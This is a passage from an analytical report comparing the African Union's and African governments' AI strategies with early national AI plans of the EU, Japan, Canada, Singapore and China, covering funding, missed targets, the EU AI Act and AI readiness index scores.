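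The strategy may not have achieved much as a negotiating text. The main results on AI in the Global Digital Compact were an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance, and Yilma and Wodajo think these left hardly any room for a distinctly African position.

Their criticism of the strategy as a route to law is stronger. The AU proposes model laws for its members to adapt but doesn't say who will write them or when. Until those exist, it points governments to "emerging best practices" such as the EU's AI Act, a Canadian AI law and a British AI regulation. Canada had not passed its law when Yilma and Wodajo wrote, and Britain had not formally introduced a regulation. That leaves the EU's act as the only finished example of the three, and the drafters of Ethiopia's bill have already copied much of it.

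### What the AU can compel

The African Union's AI strategy requires very little of its members. An AU treaty binds only the governments that ratify it, and the strategy is weaker still because there is nothing to ratify. Even for treaties, ratification can take a long time. The closest precedent is the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, which the AU adopted in 2014. At Sharm El Sheikh in 2019, ministers were still asking each other to speed up ratification, and the convention came into force only in June 2023. Many governments had meanwhile written their own laws based on European models.

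The AU has little financial leverage either. Its 2025 budget was $608 million, of which foreign partners were to provide 58% and member states' regular contributions 33%, according to the African Union's *Decisions* (2024). Partners were to pay about 87% of the budget for the Commission's programmes. Faki Mahamat warned in Accra that a recent cut in the ceiling on members' contributions would increase this dependence, and that partners tended to pay out less than they had promised. The AI strategy has no budget of its own. The AU can offer training, model documents and chances for officials to share experience, which may help governments that want a strategy, but it has no obvious way to get other governments to act.

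Some EU member states published national AI strategies before the European Commission presented its own in 2018, just as several African governments did before the AU. But EU institutions can pass laws that apply directly in every member state, as they did with the AI Act. The AU has no such power, so an African government that ignores the continental strategy will not face an equivalent law later.

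According to Yilma and Wodajo, a study of six North African countries by George Ogoh, Damien Eke and Bernd Stahl found that the countries' AI policies increasingly resembled those of Europe and North America and did not match the Africa-centred approach of the AU's strategy. But several of those countries wrote their plans before 2024, so they could hardly have followed the strategy.

### The blueprint and the declaration

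The Smart Africa Alliance, a partnership of African governments that promotes digital development, offered governments continental advice three years before the AU did, in its *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* (2021). The blueprint's five themes are skills, moving AI from the laboratory to the market, networking, infrastructure and regulation. The AU cites it as one of the earlier efforts behind its own strategy, and a Smart Africa official is among the strategy's contributors.

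The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, a more ambitious document, followed at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. The AU and 49 African countries support it (Adedeji, Tchakounté and Yusuff, 2026, *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum*). Only 17 countries are on the OECD's list of adopters, so at least 32 of the signatories had no adopted national strategy a year later.

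The African Union's strategy proposes a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, about 100 times the AU's entire budget for 2025. Adedeji and colleagues still described the fund as "proposed" in April 2026. The East African Community, a smaller regional bloc, has gone further by adopting an AI fund and a coordination framework, iAfrica reported in May.

The other proposal is an African AI Scientific Panel of experts from Africa and the diaspora, who would promote research on AI's risks, opportunities and economic effects on the continent. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in it, because UN members had agreed seven months earlier to create an international panel with a similar role. An African panel could still be useful if it studied questions that a global one would neglect, such as how AI systems perform in African languages. In 2025 Yilma and Wodajo described the African panel as a pledge, and nobody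 seems to have announced its members since.

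## What did the EU, Japan and other early movers plan?

The African Union set no deadline when it asked its members to write national AI strategies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked EU member states to do the same in December 2018 and gave them until mid-2019, but 18 of the 28 missed the deadline. The EU has met some of its other early targets and missed several, and its current plan has different priorities from the first one.

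Japan's government has replaced its 2017 strategy several times, and Canada and Singapore have each published a second version. China's 2017 plan remains in force, but newer documents guide much of the current work. Most of the first plans paid for research, while the later ones focus more on computing power and on getting companies and governments to use AI.

| Government | First plan | Money attached to it | Later version |
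|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, March 2017 | C$125 million over five years | Second phase, June 2022 |
| Japan | Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy, March 2017 | Ministries' own research budgets | AI Basic Plan, first adopted December 2025 |
| Singapore | AI Singapore, a research programme, May 2017; first full strategy, November 2019 | S$150 million over five years | National AI Strategy 2.0, December 2023 |
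| China | New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | No central total | "AI Plus" guidelines, August 2025 |
| EU | *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, April 2018 | €1.5 billion for 2018–2020 | AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 |

### The EU's first plan

In October 2017, European leaders asked the European Commission for a common approach to AI. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, published in April 2018, set out three aims: to strengthen the EU's technology and spread the use of AI, to prepare workers and schools for the changes AI would bring, and to provide a suitable ethical and legal framework. Two weeks earlier, 24 member states and Norway had signed a declaration promising to work together.

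The EU's main worry was money. In 2016, private investment in AI was about €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. Officials estimated that companies and public bodies in the EU together spent €4–5 billion on AI research and development in 2017. They wanted the total to reach at least €20 billion for 2018–2020 and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade.

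The Commission's own share was small. It planned to put €1.5 billion from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, into AI over three years, about 70% more than before. It expected its partnerships with industry to add €2.5 billion, and nearly all the rest had to come from national governments and companies. In these fields EU law lets the Commission support and coordinate member states but leaves most of the responsibility with them. France alone announced €1.5 billion for 2018–2022, and Germany €3 billion for 2019–2025, according to *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) by the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending.

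In December, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) set out the details in 60 measures, 43 for the Commission and 17 for member states. Finland, France, Germany, Sweden and the UK already had strategies with their own budgets. The Commission encouraged the other member states to write theirs by mid-2019, with investment levels and steps for carrying them out. It also promised to update the plan every year and to agree on common indicators. It proposed spending up to €1.5 billion on large test sites where companies could try out AI products in real conditions.

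The EU started from a strong position in AI research and robotics. Europe had 32 of the world's 100 most cited AI research institutions, against 30 in the United States and 15 in China, and made more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional robots. The German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence had been running since 1988. The EU was weaker at turning research into products and getting ordinary companies to use them. In 2017, only 10% of small and medium-sized companies in the EU analysed large data sets.

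### Which targets did the EU meet?

The table covers the main commitments with a date, including later ones.

| Commitment | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion of public and private investment in total | 2018–2020 | Met |
| €1.5 billion from the EU research programme | 2018–2020 | Nearly met, at €1.4 billion |
| National strategies from all member states | Mid-2019 | Missed; 10 had one in time |
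| Annual reviews of the plan | From 2019 | Missed |
| €1 billion a year from EU programmes | 2021–2022 | Missed by €0.6 billion over two years |
| All 13 AI Factories (computing centres) in operation | End of 2025 | The Commission now gives 2026 |
| Call for AI "gigafactories" (much larger centres) | End of 2025 | Seven months late |
| Rules for most high-risk AI systems | August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 |

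The EU easily beat its €20 billion investment target. By the auditors' figures, investment reached about €16 billion in 2020 alone. But the Commission had never documented why the target was the right amount or how it would measure progress. Its 2017 baseline covered only research and development, and the later estimates probably cover more, since they start at about €8 billion for 2018. Part of the growth may therefore come from a change of definition.

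Over the same three years, the investment gap between the EU and the United States more than doubled. The Commission had set its target as a fixed sum in euros while its competitors' spending was rising fast, so the EU could meet the target and still fall further behind.

It is harder to say whether the EU has met the larger target of €20 billion a year. The Commission set up an observatory, AI Watch, to collect the figures, but its mandate to do so covered only 2019–2021, and the Commission had no comparable numbers for 2022 or 2023. The auditors recommended that the Commission reassess the target and agree with governments on who would contribute what.

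National strategies took much longer than the Commission had hoped. Ten existed by June 2019, but half of them predated its request. Four countries (Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania) still had none in mid-2023. Published strategies did not always include funding, and only nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had set multi-year public spending targets for AI.

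Some smaller schemes also disappointed. A fund for AI and blockchain start-ups was meant to attract about €1.3 billion over ten years and had paid out €394 million by the end of 2022. The auditors looked at 20 of the companies it backed and found that about half were outside the EU and 60% could not show that they were doing breakthrough work in AI. For the test sites, the Commission had committed €111 million of a planned €1.5 billion by the time of the audit. The first four projects started only in 2023, and building their sites was expected to take more than a year.

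### The 2021 revision and the AI Act

The Commission revised the coordinated plan in 2021. The new version had four objectives: good conditions for developing AI, a better path from laboratory to market, AI that works for people, and leadership in seven sectors. The sectors were the environment, health, robotics, the public sector, home affairs, transport and agriculture. The Commission planned to spend €7 billion on AI between 2021 and 2027 but left the overall investment target unchanged.

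Spending started slowly because the EU did not adopt its new research programme, Horizon Europe, until April 2021. Of the seven sectors, only health, robotics and transport had received at least 10% each of the programme's AI grants by the end of 2022. The Commission had found that the seven sectors only partly matched those in national strategies, but it did not follow up.

In 2022 the EU added a target of 75% of companies using AI by 2030. The share was 8% in 2021. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put it at 20% in 2025, so it would have to rise almost fourfold in five years to meet the target.

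The AI Act is the best-known result of the EU's early strategy, though the Commission did not plan such a law at first. In April 2018 it promised only ethics guidelines, guidance on product liability and a study of new legal problems. An expert group published the ethics guidelines a year later. They were not binding, and no institution ensured that they were applied consistently across the EU. The Commission consulted the public on stricter rules in 2020 and proposed a regulation in 2021. Parliament and the member states' governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and the final text appeared in July 2024.

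The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed rules for high-risk systems, requires openness about some others (such as systems that generate images) and adds no new rules for the rest. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In 2018 the Commission argued that basing technology on European values would give the EU a "competitive edge". The auditors found no evidence for this in the Commission's impact assessment, which did not show how the rules would affect the EU's appeal to investors. The question remains open, since a single set of rules may save companies money by sparing them 27 different national laws.

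The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models that August. The high-risk rules are late, partly because companies lack technical standards that show how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026.

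The EU therefore amended the Act before most of it applied. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. It also adds a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release. (The research briefing gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which does not fit a vote in June.)

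*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems, and that the amendment is "more cosmetic than real" because it mainly gives companies more time. The Parliament partly supports this in its press release, where it presents the preservation of the Act's main provisions as a strength. But the extra 16 months matter to companies that would otherwise have had to comply without standards, and they are a real loss for people whom such systems judge, for example when they apply for a job.

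If the new dates hold, the Act will apply in full ten years after the Commission first set out its strategy.

### The AI Continent Action Plan

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) covers five areas: computing infrastructure, data, the use of AI in important industries, skills, and help complying with the AI Act. Computing infrastructure comes first, whereas in the 2018 strategy it was a supporting item, behind research centres and services for small companies.

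The plan's largest figure is €200 billion, which the Commission hopes to "mobilise" through a programme called InvestAI. Most of this would be private money, because the Commission uses "mobilise" for investment that public funds and guarantees help to attract.

The first part of the computing plan is a network of AI Factories, centres that combine a supercomputer with data, training and support. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can apply to use them. By April 2025 the Commission had chosen 13 sites and said all would be fully operational by the end of the year. Its current web summary, *AI Continent Action Plan*, gives a target of at least 13 in operation by 2026. EuroHPC JU, the joint body that buys and runs supercomputers for the EU, now counts 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, although that number does not show how many are running.

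The best AI Factories have up to 25,000 advanced chips, but the Commission wanted more than 100,000 in each gigafactory, enough to train the most capable models. It planned up to five gigafactories and promised a call for them in the last quarter of 2025. The call came on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites in at least seven member states (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives a minimum of 100,000 chips for three of the sites but only 75,000 for the other four.

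DW (2026) reported an expected total of €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Open Future puts the firm EU commitment at about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Together, these two contributions would cover about 7% of the total. Most of the remaining public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

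The schedule is also tight. The Commission wants the gigafactories to be operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Bidders originally had until 12 November 2026, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. The organisers extended the deadline in early November, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. If the last bids arrive in February, the winners will have less than a year and a half to build some of the largest data centres in Europe, and the main budget will begin only in the final months. I expect at least some sites to open late.

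### Japan's roadmap and its revisions

Japan's first AI strategy mainly aimed to coordinate the work of three ministries. By 2016, the communications, science and economy ministries were each backing AI research at a national institute. That April, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe called for a council to direct the work, and the Strategic Council for AI Technology published the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy on 31 March 2017.

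The council chose three fields: productivity; health, medical care and welfare; and mobility. It treated information security as a subject that ran through all of them. The strategy's best-known part was a roadmap in three phases:

- **Until about 2020:** companies would use AI within separate fields, with the data they already had.
- **From 2020 to between 2025 and 2030:** AI and data would come into general use across fields.
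- **After that:** the fields would connect with one another and form a single "ecosystem".

The phases had approximate dates and described a state of the economy more than specific tasks. Researchers and companies could see where the government was heading, but it would have been hard to prove that a phase was late.

The AI Strategy 2019 was more concrete and shifted the focus from research to training people. Japan's population is ageing and its workforce shrinking, so the government wanted far more workers who could use AI. By 2025, all pupils leaving high school, about a million a year, were to have basic knowledge of mathematics, data science and AI. Another 250,000 people a year were to learn to apply AI in their own field, and about 2,000 a year were to become specialists who could create something new. A few months earlier, the government had also published its non-binding Social Principles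 of Human-Centric AI.

Japan's AI Strategy 2022, published in April of that year, added a goal of preparing for emergencies such as earthquakes and pandemics. It also put more emphasis on getting AI into use, which had been slower than planned. Seven months later the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left much of the strategy out of date. In May 2023 the government formed a new AI Strategy Council with outside experts. As chair of the G7 group of rich democracies that year, Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

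### Why Japan chose a law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including all other ministers, and requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures. Officials can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies guidance. The Act contains no fines and bans no uses of AI.

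The EU started with an AI strategy and later passed a law, while Japan's law requires a strategy and creates a permanent institution for it.

Japan left out penalties mainly because it seemed to be using too little AI. The communications ministry reported in its 2025 white paper that 26.7% of people surveyed in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. The government wanted to make Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI, and strict rules might have discouraged cautious companies even more.

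Japanese officials also thought that existing law covers most of the harm AI could cause. Someone who uses AI to commit fraud, defame a person or leak personal data can already be punished under the criminal code or the data protection law. An expert group that advised the government in early 2025 recommended new rules only where voluntary measures would not be enough. Ministries have long relied on guidelines, which they can change quickly, and in April 2024 they issued a set for businesses using AI. A detailed law might have been out of date before it took effect, and the EU's trouble with its high-risk rules partly supports this argument.

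Companies can ignore guidance. An early test of Japan's approach came in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, the social network that offers Grok, to improve its safeguards, and the minister responsible for AI raised the possibility of legal measures if it did not. The EU's amendment to the AI Act bans apps of this kind from 2 December 2026. Japan's government responded much faster, but only the EU's rule comes with a fine. The Japanese approach should work well with large companies that care about their reputation in Japan, and less well with small foreign developers that have no office there.

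Japan's cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Its four policies are to speed up the use of AI, strengthen Japan's ability to develop it, take a lead in setting international rules, and adapt work and society to AI. The government wants the share of people who use AI to reach 50% at first and later 80%, and hopes to attract about ¥1 trillion of private investment in research and development. It intends to revise the plan every year. Far more public money comes from a November 2024 decision to provide at least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for AI and semiconductors by fiscal year 2030, much of it for making chips.

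### Canada, Singapore and China

Canada's strategy aimed to keep AI researchers in the country. Some of the most important work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, came from Canadian universities, but American companies were hiring the researchers. In its March 2017 budget, the federal government gave C$125 million over five years to CIFAR, a research organisation, which used it to fund academic posts and three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The second phase, in June 2022, provided more than C$443 million over ten years and put more emphasis on moving research into companies. Canada still lacked computing power for AI, and in 2024 the government promised up to C$2 billion for it. In September 2025 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, appointed a task force to help prepare a new strategy.

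Singapore's government launched an AI programme before it wrote a strategy. AI Singapore, launched in May 2017 with up to S$150 million over five years, connected universities with companies that had problems for AI to solve. The first National AI Strategy, published in November 2019, centred on five projects, including freight planning, the care of chronic diseases and border clearance. The government replaced it four years later with the National AI Strategy 2.0, which has 15 actions and a goal of 15,000 AI practitioners, about triple the previous number. In 2024 the government added more than S$1 billion over five years for compute, skills and industry. A country of about six million people can't compete on scale, so the government concentrates on making Singapore a good place to apply AI and to test rules for it.

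China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Under the plan, China would keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council measured success by the size of the industry, and wanted the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. The plan has no central budget, and local governments and companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent supplied much of the money. Within months, for example, there were plans for a technology park in Beijing worth about €1.7 billion. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 focus more on the use of AI. They set targets for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than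 90% by 2030.

### What the first plans had, and what they lacked

The early movers mostly built their plans around existing institutions. Canada's government funded institutes in cities where leading researchers already worked, among them Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. Japan's three ministries already had their research centres, and the European Commission could raise spending through a research programme that was halfway through its term. This is one reason the plans could be fairly short, with Canada's being little more than a budget item and an organisation to spend it.

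The early movers also usually named who would pay. Canada, Singapore, France and Germany each announced a sum and a period, so people could check later whether the money had arrived. The EU's targets for its own spending were clear enough for auditors to find a shortfall of €0.6 billion, but nobody could check the target of €20 billion a year in the same way, because no government had agreed to provide a particular share.

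The early plans were weaker on measuring results. In 2018 the Commission set no performance targets beyond investment, and it never established the regular indicators it had promised. Japan's roadmap had phases but no firm tests of progress. Canada counted research chairs, students and institutes, which are easier to fund than new companies. Unlike the others, China's plan set targets for industry size, although these depend on what officials count as AI.

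None of the plans of 2017 and 2018 anticipated that a few companies would train general-purpose models at enormous cost, or that hundreds of millions of people would use them. This was the plans' largest gap, but nobody could have been expected to fill it. Canada and Japan published their strategies in March 2017, about three months before researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Compute therefore became a large item only later, with Canada's C$2 billion in 2024 and the EU's gigafactories in 2025.

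A first strategy from 2017 or 2018 is the wrong standard for an African plan written in 2025, even though both are first attempts. The governments that wrote the early strategies have stopped using most of them. Japan's lasted about two years, the EU's coordinated plan a little over two, Singapore's first full strategy four and Canada's first phase five. A government that copied one of them today would also leave out generative AI.

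The current versions are a better comparison, with some allowance for the earlier work they built on. Japan could put the prime minister in charge of AI in 2025 after eight years of councils and revisions, and the EU could plan gigafactories because it already had a joint body for buying supercomputers. Europe's auditors found missed deadlines in almost every part of a plan backed by billions of euros, so a late start or a missed review date is weak evidence that a government isn't serious about AI. It is more useful to ask whether somebody has the money and authority to do the work, and whether anyone outside the government can check the result.

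## How far behind are the African strategies?

Most of the African governments that have an AI strategy published it six to eight years after Japan published its own, and some EU governments took just as long. On policy alone, the leading African governments now score about as well as European ones. Their countries are much further behind in computing power, specialists and internet access.

### Time

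Japan's government published its first strategy on 31 March 2017. The table counts from that day.

| Government | First strategy | Time after Japan's |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 2018 | Under 2 years |
| Egypt | 2020 or 2021 | 3 or 4 years |
| Rwanda | April 2023 (text dated April 2022) | 6 years (5 by the text's date) |
| Nigeria | Draft August 2024; final version September 2025 | 7 years 5 months; 8 years 6 months |
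| Kenya | March 2025 | 8 years |
| Israel | April 2025 | 8 years |
| New Zealand | 2025 | 8 years |

Many EU governments were slow too. Mauritius published its strategy before about 23 of the 28 countries then in the EU, and four of them still had no strategy when Rwanda's cabinet approved its policy in 2023.

The table includes Israel and New Zealand because both are rich countries that published a first strategy only in 2025. New Zealand had been the last OECD member without one, according to the latest *Government AI Readiness Index* from the consultancy Oxford Insights (Iida, Rahim et al., 2026).

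Kenya and Nigeria are not especially late by world standards either. About half of the world's countries had a strategy at the end of 2025, by Faveri and Bhasin's count. In Africa the share is just under a third, so the larger gap is between African governments that have a strategy and those that don't.

The order changes if the comparison uses the plans now in force. Egypt's second edition dates from January 2025 and Kenya's strategy from March, both before the EU's AI Continent Action Plan came out in April. Nigeria's final version came out three months before Japan's AI Basic Plan. This comparison slightly favors the African governments, because the EU and Japan were revising older plans while Kenya and Nigeria were writing their first.

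### Money per person

Kenya's strategy needs at least 152 billion shillings by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*. That is $1.18 billion at about 129 shillings to the dollar, though AlgeriaTech converts it to $1.14 billion and CIPIT's *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* to $1.19 billion. The action tables from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy list projects, outcomes and indicators but no costs, so readers cannot trace the total to particular projects.

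The ministry counted 22.71 million internet users in March 2024, or 40.8% of the population, which implies 55.7 million Kenyans. The cost is therefore about 2,730 shillings per person over five years, or roughly $4.20 a year.

The EU's target is €20 billion a year for about 450 million people. That is €44 (around $50) per person, 12 times Kenya's figure.

The two numbers measure different things, however. Kenya's is an estimate of what a plan will cost, while the EU's is a target for total investment by governments and companies, most of which was always going to be private. It is also unclear how much of Kenya's total the government would pay. CIPIT writes that the government has "fully committed" to the strategy and allocated the money, but its source is a news article. Citizen Digital and The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* both describe the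 sum as what the strategy requires. The ministry hopes to attract pension funds and foreign investors, so the state's share could be much smaller than the total.

Public funding is a fairer basis for comparison. The table lists Kenya's and Rwanda's estimated costs alongside sums that other governments announced for AI, with approximate dollar figures.

| Plan | Sum | Kind of figure | Per person per year |
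|---|---|---|---|
| EU target | €20 billion a year | Public and private investment | $50 |
| Germany | €3 billion, 2019–2025 | Public money announced | $6 |
| France | €1.5 billion, 2018–2022 | Public money announced | $5 |
| Kenya | 152 billion shillings, 2025–2030 | Estimated cost | $4.20 |
| Rwanda | $76.5 million over five years | Estimated cost | $1.10 |
| Canada | C$125 million over five years from 2017 | Public money announced | $0.50 |
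| India | $1.3 billion over five years | Public money for AI infrastructure | $0.20 |

If Kenya's government paid the full cost, it would spend nearly as much per person as France and Germany planned to, and a larger share of national income than the EU's target. Kenya's $4.20 per person is about 0.2% of its annual output of roughly $2,200 per person, while the EU's €44 per person is about 0.1% of income there.

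Other African budgets are far smaller. Ethiopia's government set aside 1.13 billion birr for AI, according to Iida and colleagues. That is about $7.7 million, or six US cents per Ethiopian.

Comparing spending per person also hides a problem of scale, because a data centre costs about the same whether it serves Kenya's 56 million people or the EU's 450 million. Kenya's ministry wants to use about $590 million, half of the country's total, to expand broadband, build three data centres that can run AI and, within five years, open a national factory for AI chips. A modern factory for advanced chips costs more than $10 billion. The EU's planned gigafactories would cost more than €4 billion each if the expected total were split equally among them, so Kenya's infrastructure budget would pay for less than an eighth of one.

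India's government budgeted about the same total as Kenya's plan, but for 26 times as many people. It put the money into infrastructure and bought chips. At India's spending per person, Kenya's government would spend about $10 million a year, which would pay for a modest shared cluster but not for three data centres and a chip factory.

### Compute, internet access and skills

India's government had acquired 38,000 AI chips (GPUs) by the end of 2025, almost four times its first target. According to iAfrica, South Africa has Africa's first service that rents out GPUs over a network, with 3,000 deployed in 2025. Europe's best AI Factories have up to 25,000 GPUs each.

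The infrastructure score in the Oxford Insights index combines compute, networks and data on a scale of 0 to 100. It is the nearest substitute for a common count of chips, which does not exist for Africa, the EU and Japan. In the January 2026 edition, Japan scores 71, the EU's 27 members average 60, and the 54 African countries average 33. South Africa scores 60, slightly more than Denmark. The next African countries, Mauritius, Morocco and Egypt, score just under 50, below every EU member.

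In Kenya, 40.8% of people used the internet in 2024, compared with more than 90% in the EU and about 85% in Japan. Kenya also had 68 million mobile connections that March, more than one per person, which means far more people can be reached by phone than online. This is why the ministry wants developers to concentrate on small AI models and on "edge" systems, which run on phones and other local devices.

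The index's closest measure of skills is its development and diffusion score, which covers the size of the AI industry and the supply of people who can work in it. Japan scores 66, the EU averages 50 and Africa averages 21, less than a third of Japan's score. This is the widest gap in relative terms. NTU (2026), a Singaporean university, quotes 2022 scores for digital skills in general that show a similar pattern: 29.4 for sub-Saharan Africa, 38.6 for North Africa and 44.6 for the world.

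Even ambitious training targets would leave a large gap in AI specialists per person. Egypt's government wants 30,000 AI specialists by 2030, or about 280 per million people. Singapore's government wants 15,000 AI practitioners, or about 2,500 per million. The two governments may define a specialist differently, but probably not by enough to explain a ninefold gap.

African public servants are closer to their European colleagues in using AI. Early in 2026 the research firm Public First published a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including South Africa, Japan, Germany and France. More than 70% used AI, but only 18% thought their governments used it effectively, according to the American think tank ITIF (2026). The survey scored countries on factors such as enthusiasm, training and access to approved tools, and France came last, Min (2026) reported on Euronews. Nearly half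 of French public servants had never used AI at work.

South Africa, which has no strategy, therefore finished above France, whose government announced €1.5 billion for AI in 2018. The study sampled only about 330 people per country, and Google sponsored it. Public servants who have a computer on their desk are also less representative of the whole public service in South Africa than in France. Even so, the result suggests that a strategy and a large budget do not necessarily change how officials work.

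### The Oxford Insights ranking

The latest edition of the Oxford Insights index ranks 195 countries on 69 indicators, which the compilers group into six "pillars":

- policy capacity: a clear AI policy, resources for it and international cooperation
- governance: principles and rules that protect people
- AI infrastructure: compute, networks and data
- public sector adoption: digital services and the use of AI in government
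- development and diffusion: the AI industry and its workforce
- resilience: how well a government prepares for social, economic and security risks

The table shows four of the six, rounded to whole numbers. The EU row is a simple average of its 27 members.

| Country | Rank | Policy capacity | Governance | AI infrastructure | Development and diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14 | 70 | 80 | 71 | 66 |
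| EU average | — | 77 | 83 | 60 | 50 |
| Egypt | 52 | 100 | 68 | 48 | 48 |
| South Africa | 65 | 43 | 77 | 60 | 37 |
| Mauritius | 67 | 66 | 73 | 49 | 39 |
| Kenya | 68 | 69 | 71 | 39 | 35 |
| Nigeria | 70 | 81 | 78 | 39 | 39 |
| Rwanda | 74 | 73 | 79 | 34 | 29 |
| Angola | 141 | 16 | 53 | 31 | 14 |

Egypt, Nigeria and Rwanda all score higher than Japan on policy capacity, and Kenya is one point behind it. The five countries compared with Japan at the start of this section average 78 on policy capacity and 42 on infrastructure, while the EU averages 77 and 60. The contrast is clearest in Rwanda, which is one or two points behind Japan on governance and 37 behind on infrastructure.

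The overall ranks are closer than the infrastructure scores suggest. Egypt is ahead of Romania, Bulgaria, Slovakia and Croatia. South Africa, Mauritius, Kenya and Nigeria are ahead of Slovakia and Croatia.

Comparisons over time are less reliable because the index has changed. Until 2024 it measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, and it now measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. The six new pillars don't seem to carry equal weight, because a simple average of a country's pillar scores does not match its overall score. Egypt's rise from 65th in 2024 to 52nd may therefore be partly due to the new method.

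Oxford Insights also released the latest edition with wrong scores and ranks in December 2025, and replaced it with a corrected version in January. By then the Egyptian government had already celebrated its result. Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* gives the country's rank as 51st and its score as 57.5. In the corrected version, Egypt fell one place but still led Africa, and the average for sub-Saharan Africa rose to 29.12 from the 28.04 reported in ITWeb Africa's *Egypt tops Africa in AI readiness as strategy turns to action*. These changes are small, but Mauritius, Kenya and Nigeria are only one or two places apart, so their order is not very reliable.

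Egypt leads Africa on Oxford Insights' broad definition, but other countries lead on other indexes. Nigeria came first in Africa and 38th of 135 countries in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which assesses safeguards and institutions, allAfrica (2026) reported. It had climbed 42 places, though its score was only 45.93 out of 100. South Africa is the only African country among the 36 in a Stanford University tool for comparing AI industries and research, and it ranks last, according to Bizcommunity's *How African countries rank on AI competitiveness in 2026*.

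### Do the indexes misjudge African states?

In *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa*, Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that global readiness assessments don't fully capture African countries' progress. They reviewed seven frameworks and studied the 2022 Oxford Insights index most closely because it covered the most African countries, 52 of the African Union's 55 members, while Stanford's AI Index covered 16. In 2021, Stanford's researchers reported AI strategies in only two African countries, Kenya and Tunisia, but Mauritius had published one in 2018 and Kenya did not have one until 2025.

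Their strongest objection concerns missing data. One Oxford Insights indicator measured how much open data a country has, using a source that covered only 23 African states. Countries without a figure scored zero, the same as a country with no open data. Another indicator rated engineering education using a ranking of 1,500 universities, in which the only African ones were in Egypt and South Africa. A different ranking, based more on research output than on surveys of academics, had universities from five African countries in its top 1,000.

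Diallo and colleagues then compared four countries' scores with their laws and policies.

| Country | Rank in 2022 (of 181) | Their judgement of the score | Rank in the latest edition (of 195) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 57 | Too generous on data | 67 |
| Egypt | 65 | Too low on technology | 52 |
| Kenya | 90 | Too low on government | 68 |
| Angola | 163 | About right | 141 |

Mauritius led Africa in 2022 and scored well on data. Diallo and colleagues thought this hid weaknesses in its data protection law. It was unclear whether the regulator could prosecute offenders, people had no right to take their data from one company to another, and there was no process for keeping the law up to date.

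Egypt scored lowest on technology, although it published more AI research papers and spent more on research and development than any other African country. In 2022 its government had also made it easier to start a technology company, for example by allowing firms with no physical office. These facts only partly support a higher score. Research output is evidence of a stronger technology sector, but the start-up rule was an attempt to build one, and the score was supposed to measure the sector as it stood.

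The case for giving Kenya a higher score rested on a 2018 AI task force, a ten-year digital plan and President William Ruto's order in September 2023 to draft an AI law. Later events make the low score look reasonable. The government took seven years to get from the task force to a strategy, and it still had no AI law in December 2026. An index that counted intentions in 2022 would have overrated Kenya.

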